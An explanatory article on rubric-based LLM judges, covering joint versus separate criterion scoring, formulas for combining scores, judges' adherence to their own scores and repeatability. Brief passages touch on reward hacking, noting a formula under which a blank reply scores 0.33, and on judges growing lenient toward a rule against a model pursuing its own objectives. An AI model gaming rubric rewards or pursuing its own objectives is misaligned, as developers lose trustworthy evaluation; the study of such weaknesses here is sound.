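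Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the reply against the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Given only this rule, it found a violation, because it considered the dose and the personal recommendation medical advice. It found no violations when given all 57 rules. It still identified the missing advice to consult a paediatrician, but gave the problem less weight, treating it as a minor concern at most.

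To measure how often this happens, Liao and colleagues coded "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is consistent on a case if

verdict on the whole set = highest of the verdicts on the separate rules

If a judge answers "yes" for any rule on its own, it should also answer "yes" for the whole set. Across six judges, the share of inconsistent cases rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

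More rules provide more opportunities for a mismatch, so the increase doesn't show that judges apply each rule more leniently as the list grows. If two rules produce inconsistency in 10% of cases, and every further rule adds the same independent chance of a mismatch, 57 rules would produce it in 95%, a higher rate than any judge reached.

Comparing the verdicts on each rule gives better evidence. Depending on the judge, the violation rate differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it was nearly always lower when the judge saw the full set. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational". But all six judges were also more lenient about the rule against a model pursuing its own objectives, which a safety team would care about much more.

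The overall verdicts almost always followed from the rule verdicts given in the same call, so the inconsistency came from how the judges assessed individual rules, not from how they combined the verdicts. Some of their reasoning suggests that they analysed each rule less thoroughly when given many at once. In one case, an AI urges a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. Given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at length about whether the passenger might also be over the legal limit, and found a violation. Given all 57 rules, its analysis of that rule was "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating."

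The experiment can't show which verdict is right, because the cases have no correct answers. A judge that sees only "Be concise and conversational" may fail a long reply that it would excuse after reading "Be thorough but efficient". Courts similarly interpret a provision in light of the rest of the statute. Developers should want to avoid a judge that lets one rule override another without reporting it.

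### Three attempts to make the verdicts consistent

Liao and colleagues first changed the prompt. The strictest version made the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, much like the procedure described here. Compared with a prompt that only asked whether the response broke any rule, this reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Going through a rubric item by item therefore does not reliably keep the items from affecting one another.

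The researchers then kept the judge the same and rewrote the rules using RuleForge, their method in which a language model revises the rules to make them less ambiguous while searching for cases that remain ambiguous. They ran this ten times and tested the two most promising versions on 500 new cases. The revised rules made 17.8% and 21.4% of the cases consistent, while about 4% became inconsistent. Both versions state which rules take priority and add exemptions. The exemptions can change what the rules require as well as clarify it, so a person has to check them. Priorities alone don't reliably reduce inconsistency. When the researchers added OpenAI's own ranking to the original rules, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for one.

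Further training had the largest effect. Rewarding Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole set matched the one implied by its separate verdicts reduced inconsistency on new cases from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on separate rules, so the model became more consistent while largely keeping its stricter readings. Its reasoning about the full set also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, which fits the idea that it had reasoned too little about each rule.

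The training treats the separate verdicts as the standard, so a judge that is too strict when it sees a rule alone will become too strict everywhere. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid, and that developers should choose between the two explicitly.

### Whether separate scoring is more accurate

Judges that explain each criterion before scoring it also change some verdicts when they score criteria together instead of separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two formats using four open models, which wrote an analysis and then a verdict for each criterion. Verdicts matched most often on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes/no criteria, where Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both formats on 88.7% of criteria and Llama-3.1-8B on 73.3%.

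Qwen3-32B's verdicts in the two formats matched on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations. This is roughly what one would expect from the 88.7% match rate on individual criteria, because a conversation can have ten criteria and each has an 11% chance of a mismatch. Scores on graded scales also differed between formats when the rubric was short. On FLASK, a set of general instructions with only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, the model gave the same score in both formats 70.1% of the time. Changing only the order of the criteria could also reverse a verdict.

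Random variation can't explain these differences, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. The paper's remedy is again to train the judge to match its own separate verdicts. This raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between formats from 77.4% to 91.4% on questions about research, but didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

Two studies measure accuracy, and in both, separate scoring was more accurate. In Pan and colleagues' test of instruction following, judges did better when they judged one criterion at a time than when they judged all of them at once, though the difference might be smaller on a rubric with easier criteria.

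Zhang and colleagues, who trained small models on judges' verdicts, repeated their experiment with all the criteria in one call. In both formats, the judge wrote an explanation before each true/false verdict. Joint scoring lowered accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. It also made the judge less repeatable in seven of eight.

Under joint scoring, the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more permissive. It correctly accepted more of the criteria that a response met but also wrongly accepted more of those the response missed. "True" verdicts increased much more for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric than for those near the end, so a developer who always lists safety first could get a more lenient safety verdict than one who lists it last. The judge's explanations also supported its verdicts much less often.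 For the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, joint scoring changed the rate of "true" verdicts much less and caused no consistent decline in how well explanations supported verdicts.

A judge that accepts nearly every criterion also gives a model less to learn from, because many responses get the same total. When the weaker judge scored answers to science questions, the share of response pairs with tied rewards rose from 26% to 64% for one of the trained models. All eight responses in a group got the same reward in a third of cases, compared with 3% under separate scoring. Ties increased only slightly on medical questions.

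The effect on the trained models was smaller than these figures suggest. Separate scoring produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The largest difference was on ResearchQA, where a model trained with the weaker judge scored 0.371 with separate scoring and 0.332 with joint scoring. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both the judge and the trained model, each format did better on two of four test sets. Separate scoring is therefore easier to justify when the criterion scores themselves matter than when they only contribute to a training reward.

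### The cost of separate calls and the uses of joint ones

Separate scoring multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises by far less. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an ibuprofen question and its answer take up 500 tokens, each of the four criteria takes 100, and the judge writes 100 tokens about each. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, then, counted in input tokens:

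joint cost = 500 + 4 × 100 + 5 × 400 = 2,900

separate cost = 4 × (500 + 100) + 5 × 400 = 4,400

Making four times as many calls costs about 1.5 times as much, because the judge writes the same amount in both formats and only the input is repeated. The difference is much larger for long inputs. Scoring a 50,000-token transcript on 38 criteria, the number in Petri's built-in rubric, would cost about 26 times as much with separate calls at these prices. Discounts for text that a model has recently processed would reduce the difference, and hidden reasoning could increase or reduce it.

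Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their current LLM judges in both formats. The format didn't affect their main conclusions about how these judges compare with Jev and the Decider, the two models that return only probabilities. This is only weak evidence that the format matters less for current judges, because the comparison could have the same outcome even if the format changed individual judges' accuracy.

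Joint scoring also helps when one fault could count under two criteria, as answer A's missing advice could under safety and completeness. A judge given both criteria can avoid penalizing the answer twice. In separate calls, the judge scoring completeness isn't given the safety criterion, so the rubric writer has to state in the completeness criterion that faults covered by safety don't count.

An earlier question can even improve a later rating. In the study of explanations for refused requests, Arunkumar V used a single prompt to have GPT-6 Luna rate each explanation on three points: whether its reasons were correct, whether acting on it would reverse the decision, and its overall quality. Arunkumar V then measured how well each rating identified the useful explanations, meaning those that could lead to a different decision. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful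 explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

On 700 explanations, the quality rating scored 0.94 when the judge gave it after answering the other two questions and 0.89 when it gave the rating in a separate call. Assessing whether the advice would work apparently influenced the judge's rating of overall quality. This is the same kind of influence as the halo effect, but here it made the rating more useful.

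The benefit is limited, though. The direct question about whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.96 in the joint prompt and 0.97 on its own, so a developer who wants to know this can ask it separately with no loss. The quality rating may also have improved only because it became more like the answer to that question, which would make it a better summary but leave it with less information of its own to add.

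In the ibuprofen rubric, safety is worth scoring in its own call, because a low safety score may be reason enough not to use the answer. Accuracy, completeness and clarity could share a call if their scores only contribute to a total. To check this arrangement before relying on it, the developer could score about a hundred answers in both formats, randomizing the order of criteria in the joint calls, and have people score the criteria on which the formats disagree. If the formats often disagree, the choice matters for this rubric, and the developer can choose the one closer to the human scores.

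## Combining criterion scores into an overall score

Even if every criterion score is right, the rule for combining them can decide which answer wins. Suppose the developer of the ibuprofen rubric weights accuracy at 0.4, safety at 0.3, completeness at 0.2 and clarity at 0.1. The weighted sums are:

A = 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1

B = 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.8

Answer A wins despite its 2 for safety.

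### Five rules applied to the same scores

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4.1 | 3.8 | A |
| Minimum (the lowest criterion score counts) | 2 | 3 | B |
| Gate (reject if safety is below 3, otherwise use the weighted sum) | rejected | 3.8 | B |
| Model fitted to human ratings | depends on the ratings | depends on the ratings | either |
| Judge's own choice | depends on the judge | depends on the judge | either |

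In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and notes that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost points by meeting easier ones. Giving safety more weight can help, but B overtakes A only once safety has a weight of about 0.39, if the other three weights shrink in proportion.

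The minimum rule uses the lowest criterion score as the overall score, so a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. But it treats all criteria as equally important, so a safe answer that is hard to read would score as low as a clear but dangerous one. A single mistakenly low score can also determine the result, and a longer rubric gives the judge more chances to make that mistake.

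A gate makes one criterion a requirement but still lets high scores on the others make up for low ones. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a gate in a machining task. The agent's cutting program scores 0 if it fails a collision check, however close the part's shape is to the reference. For other tasks, the benchmark uses weighted sums and plain averages of yes/no answers.

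A one-point difference on the gated criterion can decide the whole result. If the judge had given answer A a 3 for safety, A would have passed the gate and won with a weighted sum of 4.4. A gate therefore needs a criterion that judges apply reliably, and the most important criteria aren't necessarily the most reliable.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash on research reports by three AI systems. The rubrics gave a weight of 1 to details that are nice to have, 2 to supporting points and 3 to core findings:

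| Weight | Paired verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The two judges disagreed on almost one core criterion in five. Each question had about two core criteria on average, so if the disagreements were independent, a gate that required a report to meet all of them could give different results depending on the judge for up to a third of the reports. The comparison is only between two models, so it doesn't show which was right.

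### Yes/no criteria and negative weights

For yes/no criteria, the standard formula is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so a response that "meets" it loses points. Here is an invented yes/no rubric for the ibuprofen question:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor first | 5 | no | yes |
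| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | yes | no |
| Suggests a suitable alternative painkiller | 2 | yes | yes |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure tablet | −5 | no | no |

The positive weights total 10, so A scores 5/10 = 0.5 and B scores 7/10 = 0.7. An answer can reach 1 by meeting every positive criterion and avoiding the fault, because the denominator excludes the penalty.

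Suppose answer C suggests paracetamol but also claims that ibuprofen is safe with any tablet. Its score would be (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3. Software commonly raises negative totals to 0, so C would get the same score as a blank reply, even though C could hurt someone.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that avoids this tie by giving credit for each fault a response avoids:

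score = (positive weights met + penalties avoided) / sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

C, the dangerous answer, now scores 2/15 = 0.13 and correctly ranks last, but a model can score 5/15 = 0.33 by leaving its reply blank. For answers to the same question, this formula only shifts and rescales the unclipped version of the standard one, so the two formulas can rank answers differently only where clipping has created a tie. The formulas can differ more when a developer averages scores over many questions, because the credit for avoiding faults varies between rubrics.

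A rubric whose criteria all describe faults needs a separate scoring rule, since it has no positive weights to divide by. Rao and Callison-Burch's tool, Autorubric, starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of the penalties that the response triggers.

The standard formula also works for graded scores. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a judge that scores each criterion from 0 to 4. If an answer scores 4 on a criterion with weight 10 and 2 on a criterion with weight 5, it earns 10 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 50 of 60 possible points, for an overall score of 0.83.

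Negative weights make it easy to get a sign wrong. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two model-written rubrics that each contain a "pitfall" with a weight of −1. The medical pitfall describes a fault (failing to mention a risk of treatment), but the chemistry pitfall describes good behaviour (the answer "must not" make a certain false assumption). If a judge took the wording literally, the negative weight would penalize good chemistry answers. For training, the researchers gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, which fixes the chemistry criterion but would reward the medical omission. Both criteria's titles begin with "Avoid", so a judge might still work out what they mean.

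### Where the weights come from

Experts set the weights in *Agents' Last Exam*, but other systems have a model set them. *MatrixReward* (2026) prompts a model to write three to five criteria for each question and weight each from 1 to 3, with 3 for a core requirement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists further options, including weights learned from people's preferences and weights that change during training.

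A judge can also write its own criteria, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys systems that do. If the judge writes criteria or chooses weights separately for each response, it may apply different standards to two answers to the same question. The developer can avoid this by storing one rubric for both answers, as RULERS does with its checklist.

A criterion's weight also doesn't fully determine how much it influences the result. In the weighted sums for A and B, A's lead of 0.3 breaks down as follows:

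0.4 (accuracy) − 0.6 (safety) + 0.4 (completeness) + 0.1 (clarity) = 0.3

If completeness has half the weight of accuracy, but two answers differ by two points on completeness and only one on accuracy, both criteria contribute equally to the difference in overall scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes the same problem in training. Even when a judge correctly identifies which criteria a response meets, the gap between its scores for meeting and missing a criterion can be wider on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights have unequal effects.

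### Whether a judge's verdict follows from its own scores

When the judge chooses the overall score itself, nothing guarantees that it uses the criterion scores it has just written. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which it does so *schematic adherence*. To measure it, they fit a regression that predicts a judge's overall scores from its criterion scores:

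overall score = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The regression picks the weights b that reproduce the judge's overall scores most closely. Schematic adherence is the share of their variance that it explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the overall scores and their average)

R² is 1 when one fixed set of weights reproduces every overall score, and 0 when the criterion scores predict the overall scores no better than guessing the average. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, which could capture a judge that gives safety more weight when an answer is otherwise correct. They took the higher of the two R² values.

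Their experiment followed nearly the whole procedure described here. The judges compared answers to Arena-Hard's 500 requests with a baseline model's answers. For each of the five criteria, a judge wrote a brief justification and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then had to consider how much each criterion should count for that task before giving an overall verdict on the same scale.

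| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–90% |

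The worst judge's criterion scores barely predict its verdict, so a developer who read its five justifications would have little idea why one answer won. According to Feuer and colleagues, conciseness also had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts, although it was one of the five criteria.

These judges are small or old by current standards, and their results differ so much that they can't be assumed to hold for a current model. Reasoning first also improved adherence, reducing the unexplained variance on the same set of answers by about 9 percentage points for QwQ and 17 for DeepSeek.

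Part of the unexplained variance comes from the measurement. When the software couldn't find a score in the judge's output, it recorded a tie. This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores, but for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's in the settings without reasoning. GPT-3.5 gave no usable safety score in a third of cases. These failures weaken the link between criterion scores and verdicts, but a failure rate of 17% can't account for most of the 87–90% of variance left unexplained for DeepSeek. Rounding has a smaller effect. A judge that calculated an exact weighted average and then rounded it to the nearest of five verdicts would leave roughly 8% of the variance unexplained, if its verdicts had a standard deviation of one step.

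A more serious objection is that the prompt told the judges to change the weights from task to task, while the regression assumes that the weights never change. Take a judge that goes only by correctness on half the questions and only by style on the other half. Its verdicts always follow from its scores. If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, however, the regression explains only

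R² = (1 + r) / 2

With unrelated scores, that figure is 50%, so the judge would appear to ignore half of its own assessment even though it was following the instructions. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for different clusters of questions, which could test this, but the figures in the table all use one set of weights.

The paper's other main finding weakens this objection. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, which the paper interprets as a failure to tell the criteria apart. With r = 0.93, the formula gives an R² of over 96%, because a judge that gives nearly the same score on every criterion reaches nearly the same verdict whichever criterion it uses. So if the criterion scores were that similar in individual comparisons, changing weights couldn't explain the low adherence.

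The correlations are averages over four judges, and the paper doesn't specify whether they were calculated from individual comparisons or from each model's average scores. Model averages would correlate much more strongly, since a model that writes better answers tends to win on most criteria. If the correlations were calculated from those averages, they would show much less about how judges treat a single answer, and the changing weights could still explain a good deal.

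*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up with the same four judges, attributes low adherence mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design. The design may well contribute, but the judges' unexplained variance ranged from 26% to 90% with the same rubric and requests, so the choice of judge evidently matters a great deal too.

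The 2025 paper also found that adherence rose to almost 100% after the verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. Feuer and colleagues conclude that Elo hides the judges' inconsistency. But the ranking had only about a dozen ratings, one per model, and the regression with squares and products has 21 coefficients, enough to fit a dozen ratings perfectly whatever they are. Averaging over 500 requests also removes much of the random variation in single verdicts, so a judge with low adherence can still rank models sensibly.

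Rao and Callison-Burch fitted a similar regression to marks on four chemistry exam questions, which teaching assistants had graded by adding up points. On three questions, the marks for individual criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the totals. On the fourth they explained only 54%, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria. A fixed formula therefore produces high adherence automatically, for people as well as models. But high adherence doesn't make a score accurate. A judge that chose its verdict first and then filled in matching criterion scores would also have an R² close to 1.

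### Comparing formulas with judges that choose

Gunjal and colleagues compared a formula with a judge's own overall rating by training Qwen2.5-7B with each on medical and scientific questions. Stronger models had written a rubric for each question from a reference answer, labelling every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the first method, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion yes or no, and a formula added up the weights of those judged yes, which were 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the second, the same judge read the whole rubric with its labels and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

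The judge's rating produced the best models overall. Compared with a rating given without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench uses yes/no criteria, so it might have been expected to favour the formula.

However, the two methods differ in more than how they combine scores, because one scored the criteria separately while the other considered them together and wrote no criterion scores. Gunjal and colleagues also chose the numerical weights by hand. They suggest that a fixed weighted sum can be brittle but is easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer. Their result is evidence that one overall rating based on a rubric can be a good training signal, but not that a judge combines its own criterion scores better than a formula would.

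Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, tested this more directly by giving both methods the same criterion scores. A model rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, with scores from 0 to 3 for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, and wrote no explanations. One method showed the model the query, the passage and the four scores, and asked for an overall score from 0 to 3. The other added the four scores and converted the total using fixed thresholds:

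| Sum of the four scores | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Farzi and Dietz then used the overall scores to rank search systems and measured how closely the rankings matched those based on human ratings. Across three models, three data sets and several measures, the model's choice did better in 16 comparisons, the sum in 17, and three were ties. These comparisons overlap, but they give no reason to prefer either method in general.

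The results varied by model. With FLAN-T5-large, the smallest of the three, the model's choice did better in nine of 12 comparisons. With Llama-3-8B, the sum did better in eight. The largest differences favoured the sum. On one measure, its ranking correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking, compared with 0.35 for the model's choice. The sum had an advantage because Farzi and Dietz had tuned its thresholds on a separate set of human ratings.

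### Fitting the combination to human ratings

With enough human ratings, a developer can also fit a model to combine the scores, as RULERS does with a regression. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with a technical support chatbot, eight on criteria such as conciseness and citations and one on the user's overall satisfaction. Each question had a separate call, and GPT-3.5 gave no explanations. The network took GPT-3.5's probabilities for every possible answer to each question and learned to predict how satisfied a particular person would be.

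The training data were 741 ratings of synthetic conversations by 24 people. In the test, 13 of them talked to the chatbots themselves and rated 223 conversations:

| Method of predicting overall satisfaction | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.14 |
| Same rating, adjusted to each person | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine answers, not adjusted to each person | 0.20 |
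| Network using all nine answers, adjusted to each person | 0.35 |
| Network using each person's own criterion ratings | 0.63 |

Asking about more criteria clearly helped. Leaving out the question on whether the chatbot cited sources reduced the neural network's correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, though leaving out the one on redundancy made no real difference. But the test didn't include a simple average of the criterion scores, so it doesn't show that a neural network was necessary. Adjusting to each person also mattered as much as the extra criteria in this test, and a developer often has no particular person's taste to match.

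The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the published error and correlation can't both be right for the same ratings. On the synthetic conversations, the network's typical error was 0.40 points, compared with 0.82 for always predicting the average rating, which would mean the network explained about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. But its correlation with the ratings was 0.40, which would mean it explained at most 16%.

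If the correlations are right, the last row of the table makes the LLM judges' low schematic adherence look less unusual. A correlation of 0.63 corresponds to about 39% of the variance, so most of the variation in people's overall ratings didn't follow from their own criterion ratings either. The comparison is rough because Hashemi and colleagues made predictions for new conversations, which is harder than fitting a regression to existing scores, and because satisfaction probably depends on things their eight criteria don't cover.

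### The argument for a formula and its exceptions

The argument for formulas predates language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with predictions from simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes later found that even formulas with equal weights often beat experts. He argued that people are good at deciding what matters and assessing it, but bad at combining the results consistently. For an LLM judge, this would mean having the model score the criteria and a program combine the scores.

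The exact weights often matter little because the criteria are correlated. Suppose scores on the four ibuprofen criteria vary equally across many answers, and every pair has a correlation of r. The correlation between totals calculated with equal weights and totals calculated with the developer's weights is

√[(r + (1 − r) × 0.25) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.30)]

where 0.25 and 0.30 are the sums of the squared weights. With r = 0.6, the average in the former consultants' ratings of research reports, the result is 0.99. Even with unrelated criteria it is 0.91. A halo effect would make the weights matter even less. Answers A and B are exactly the kind of case where weights do matter, because A is much worse on one criterion and better on all the others.

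Recent results with LLM judges fit this argument. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the weighting. None of the alternatives, including one that grouped the criteria into a hierarchy, was consistently better. In a smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, while one trained with them scored 37.2%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the labels helped. Using only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%, so including the other criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them.

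The analogy with Meehl's studies is limited because researchers could check whether a prisoner had reoffended, but no later event shows how much safety should count in an answer about ibuprofen. For LLM judges, a formula's main advantage is that it applies the same priorities to every response and lets anyone recalculate the score, but someone still has to decide whether those priorities are right.

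Meehl also described the best-known exception, in which a formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema this week, as usual, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. Similarly, if an answer recommends ten times the safe dose of ibuprofen, a sensible judge would fail it, even if the rest of the answer is excellent and the weighted sum of its rubric scores is high.

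Fixed weights can also miss connections between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes weighted sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. Suppose one criterion asks for a suitable alternative to ibuprofen and another for the correct dose of that alternative. An answer that recommends naproxen fails the first, because naproxen causes much the same problems with blood pressure, but it could still earn points for the correct dose of naproxen. To prevent this, the paper represents the dependencies between criteria as a graph and uses them to calculate the reward.

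A simple formula can handle this case if the developer anticipates it, for example by counting the dose only when the alternative is suitable. It's less clear how often such connections affect judges' verdicts in practice. In the experiment by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, adding squares and products of the criterion scores explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance. But those products had the same weights for every question, so they couldn't capture a connection that exists in only a few questions.

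A developer can calculate the overall score with a formula, also ask the judge for one, and then read the responses where the two scores differ most. If the formula gives answer A a 4.1 and the judge gives it a 2 because of the missing advice, the rubric probably needs a safety gate. If the judge gives A a 2 but can't cite a criterion that justifies it, the formula is the safer choice.

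## Repeatability, severity and changes of model version

Suppose a developer publishes only answers with an overall score of at least 4. Answer A on ibuprofen passes with a weighted sum of 4.1. If the judge gives it 4 for accuracy instead of 5 on a second run, the total drops to 3.7 and the answer fails. A judge that scores every criterion one point lower would give it 3.1, and an update to the judge model could have the same effect. These problems are separate, because a judge can repeat its scores exactly and still be too harsh, or score well now and differently after an update.

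### Scoring the same answer twice

Language models choose words partly at random, and the *temperature* setting controls how much. At zero, a model should always pick the most likely word, so the same prompt should always produce the same verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested this with four judges on fixed model versions. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a baseline answer, repeated every comparison ten times, and wrote an explanation before each verdict. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of user requests, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% of verdicts on another set, AlpacaEval.

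The likely cause is rounding, though Ayyagari didn't test this. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. A commercial service that processes many users' requests together may change that order. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the explanation follows from that word. If rounding is the cause, a long explanation gives a judge more opportunities to diverge before it reaches the score.

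The disagreements came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 5%. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with single criteria. Over five runs on the chemistry answers, Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of decisions, always where its average probability for "met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its score on only 71 of 82 graded decisions.

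Averages vary much less between runs than single scores do. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored about 9,000 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning Arena-Hard unchanged moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. A developer who compares models over hundreds of questions can usually tolerate this variation, but it is a bigger problem for one who uses the judge to approve individual answers.

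Rankings can still change when models have similar scores. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of Ayyagari's pairs of runs, while with Gemini they never did. But most of the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks came from the limited number of prompts, so many of those ranks would have remained uncertain even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

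Systems that write a new rubric each time add another source of variation. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured the judge's variation separately by keeping the rubrics fixed and having the judge score 400 code changes five times. The scores varied less with reasoning switched off than with medium reasoning effort, but the comparison didn't cover accuracy.

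### Repeatable and biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, which mostly chose between two answers. They measured repeatability for 17 of the judges, using Krippendorff's alpha between runs at temperature zero. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer, so a value of 0.192 means that a judge chose one position about 69% of the time. These are some of the results on MT-Bench:

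| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Verdicts that changed after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also the most biased. A judge can be both, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. MiniMax M2.7 changed almost as many verdicts as Qwen did after the answers were swapped, but its changes went in both directions about equally, so it had little overall bias.

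A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favour an answer for its position, but it could be just as repeatable by giving every answer a 3. The study switched off or limited hidden reasoning where it could, partly because reasoning sometimes left no room for the verdict. Results may differ for judges that reason fully.

Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9%, so even if chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.70. The published value is 0.51. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, which would account for much of the difference.

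Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that judges mostly repeat the same mistakes. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

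### Why a reliability coefficient may not describe the judge

Some researchers use reliability coefficients from school testing to assess judges. One of them, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, treats the yes/no criteria in a rubric as questions in a test and measures how far they rank responses in the same way. With K criteria whose average correlation is r, it is approximately

KR-20 ≈ K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

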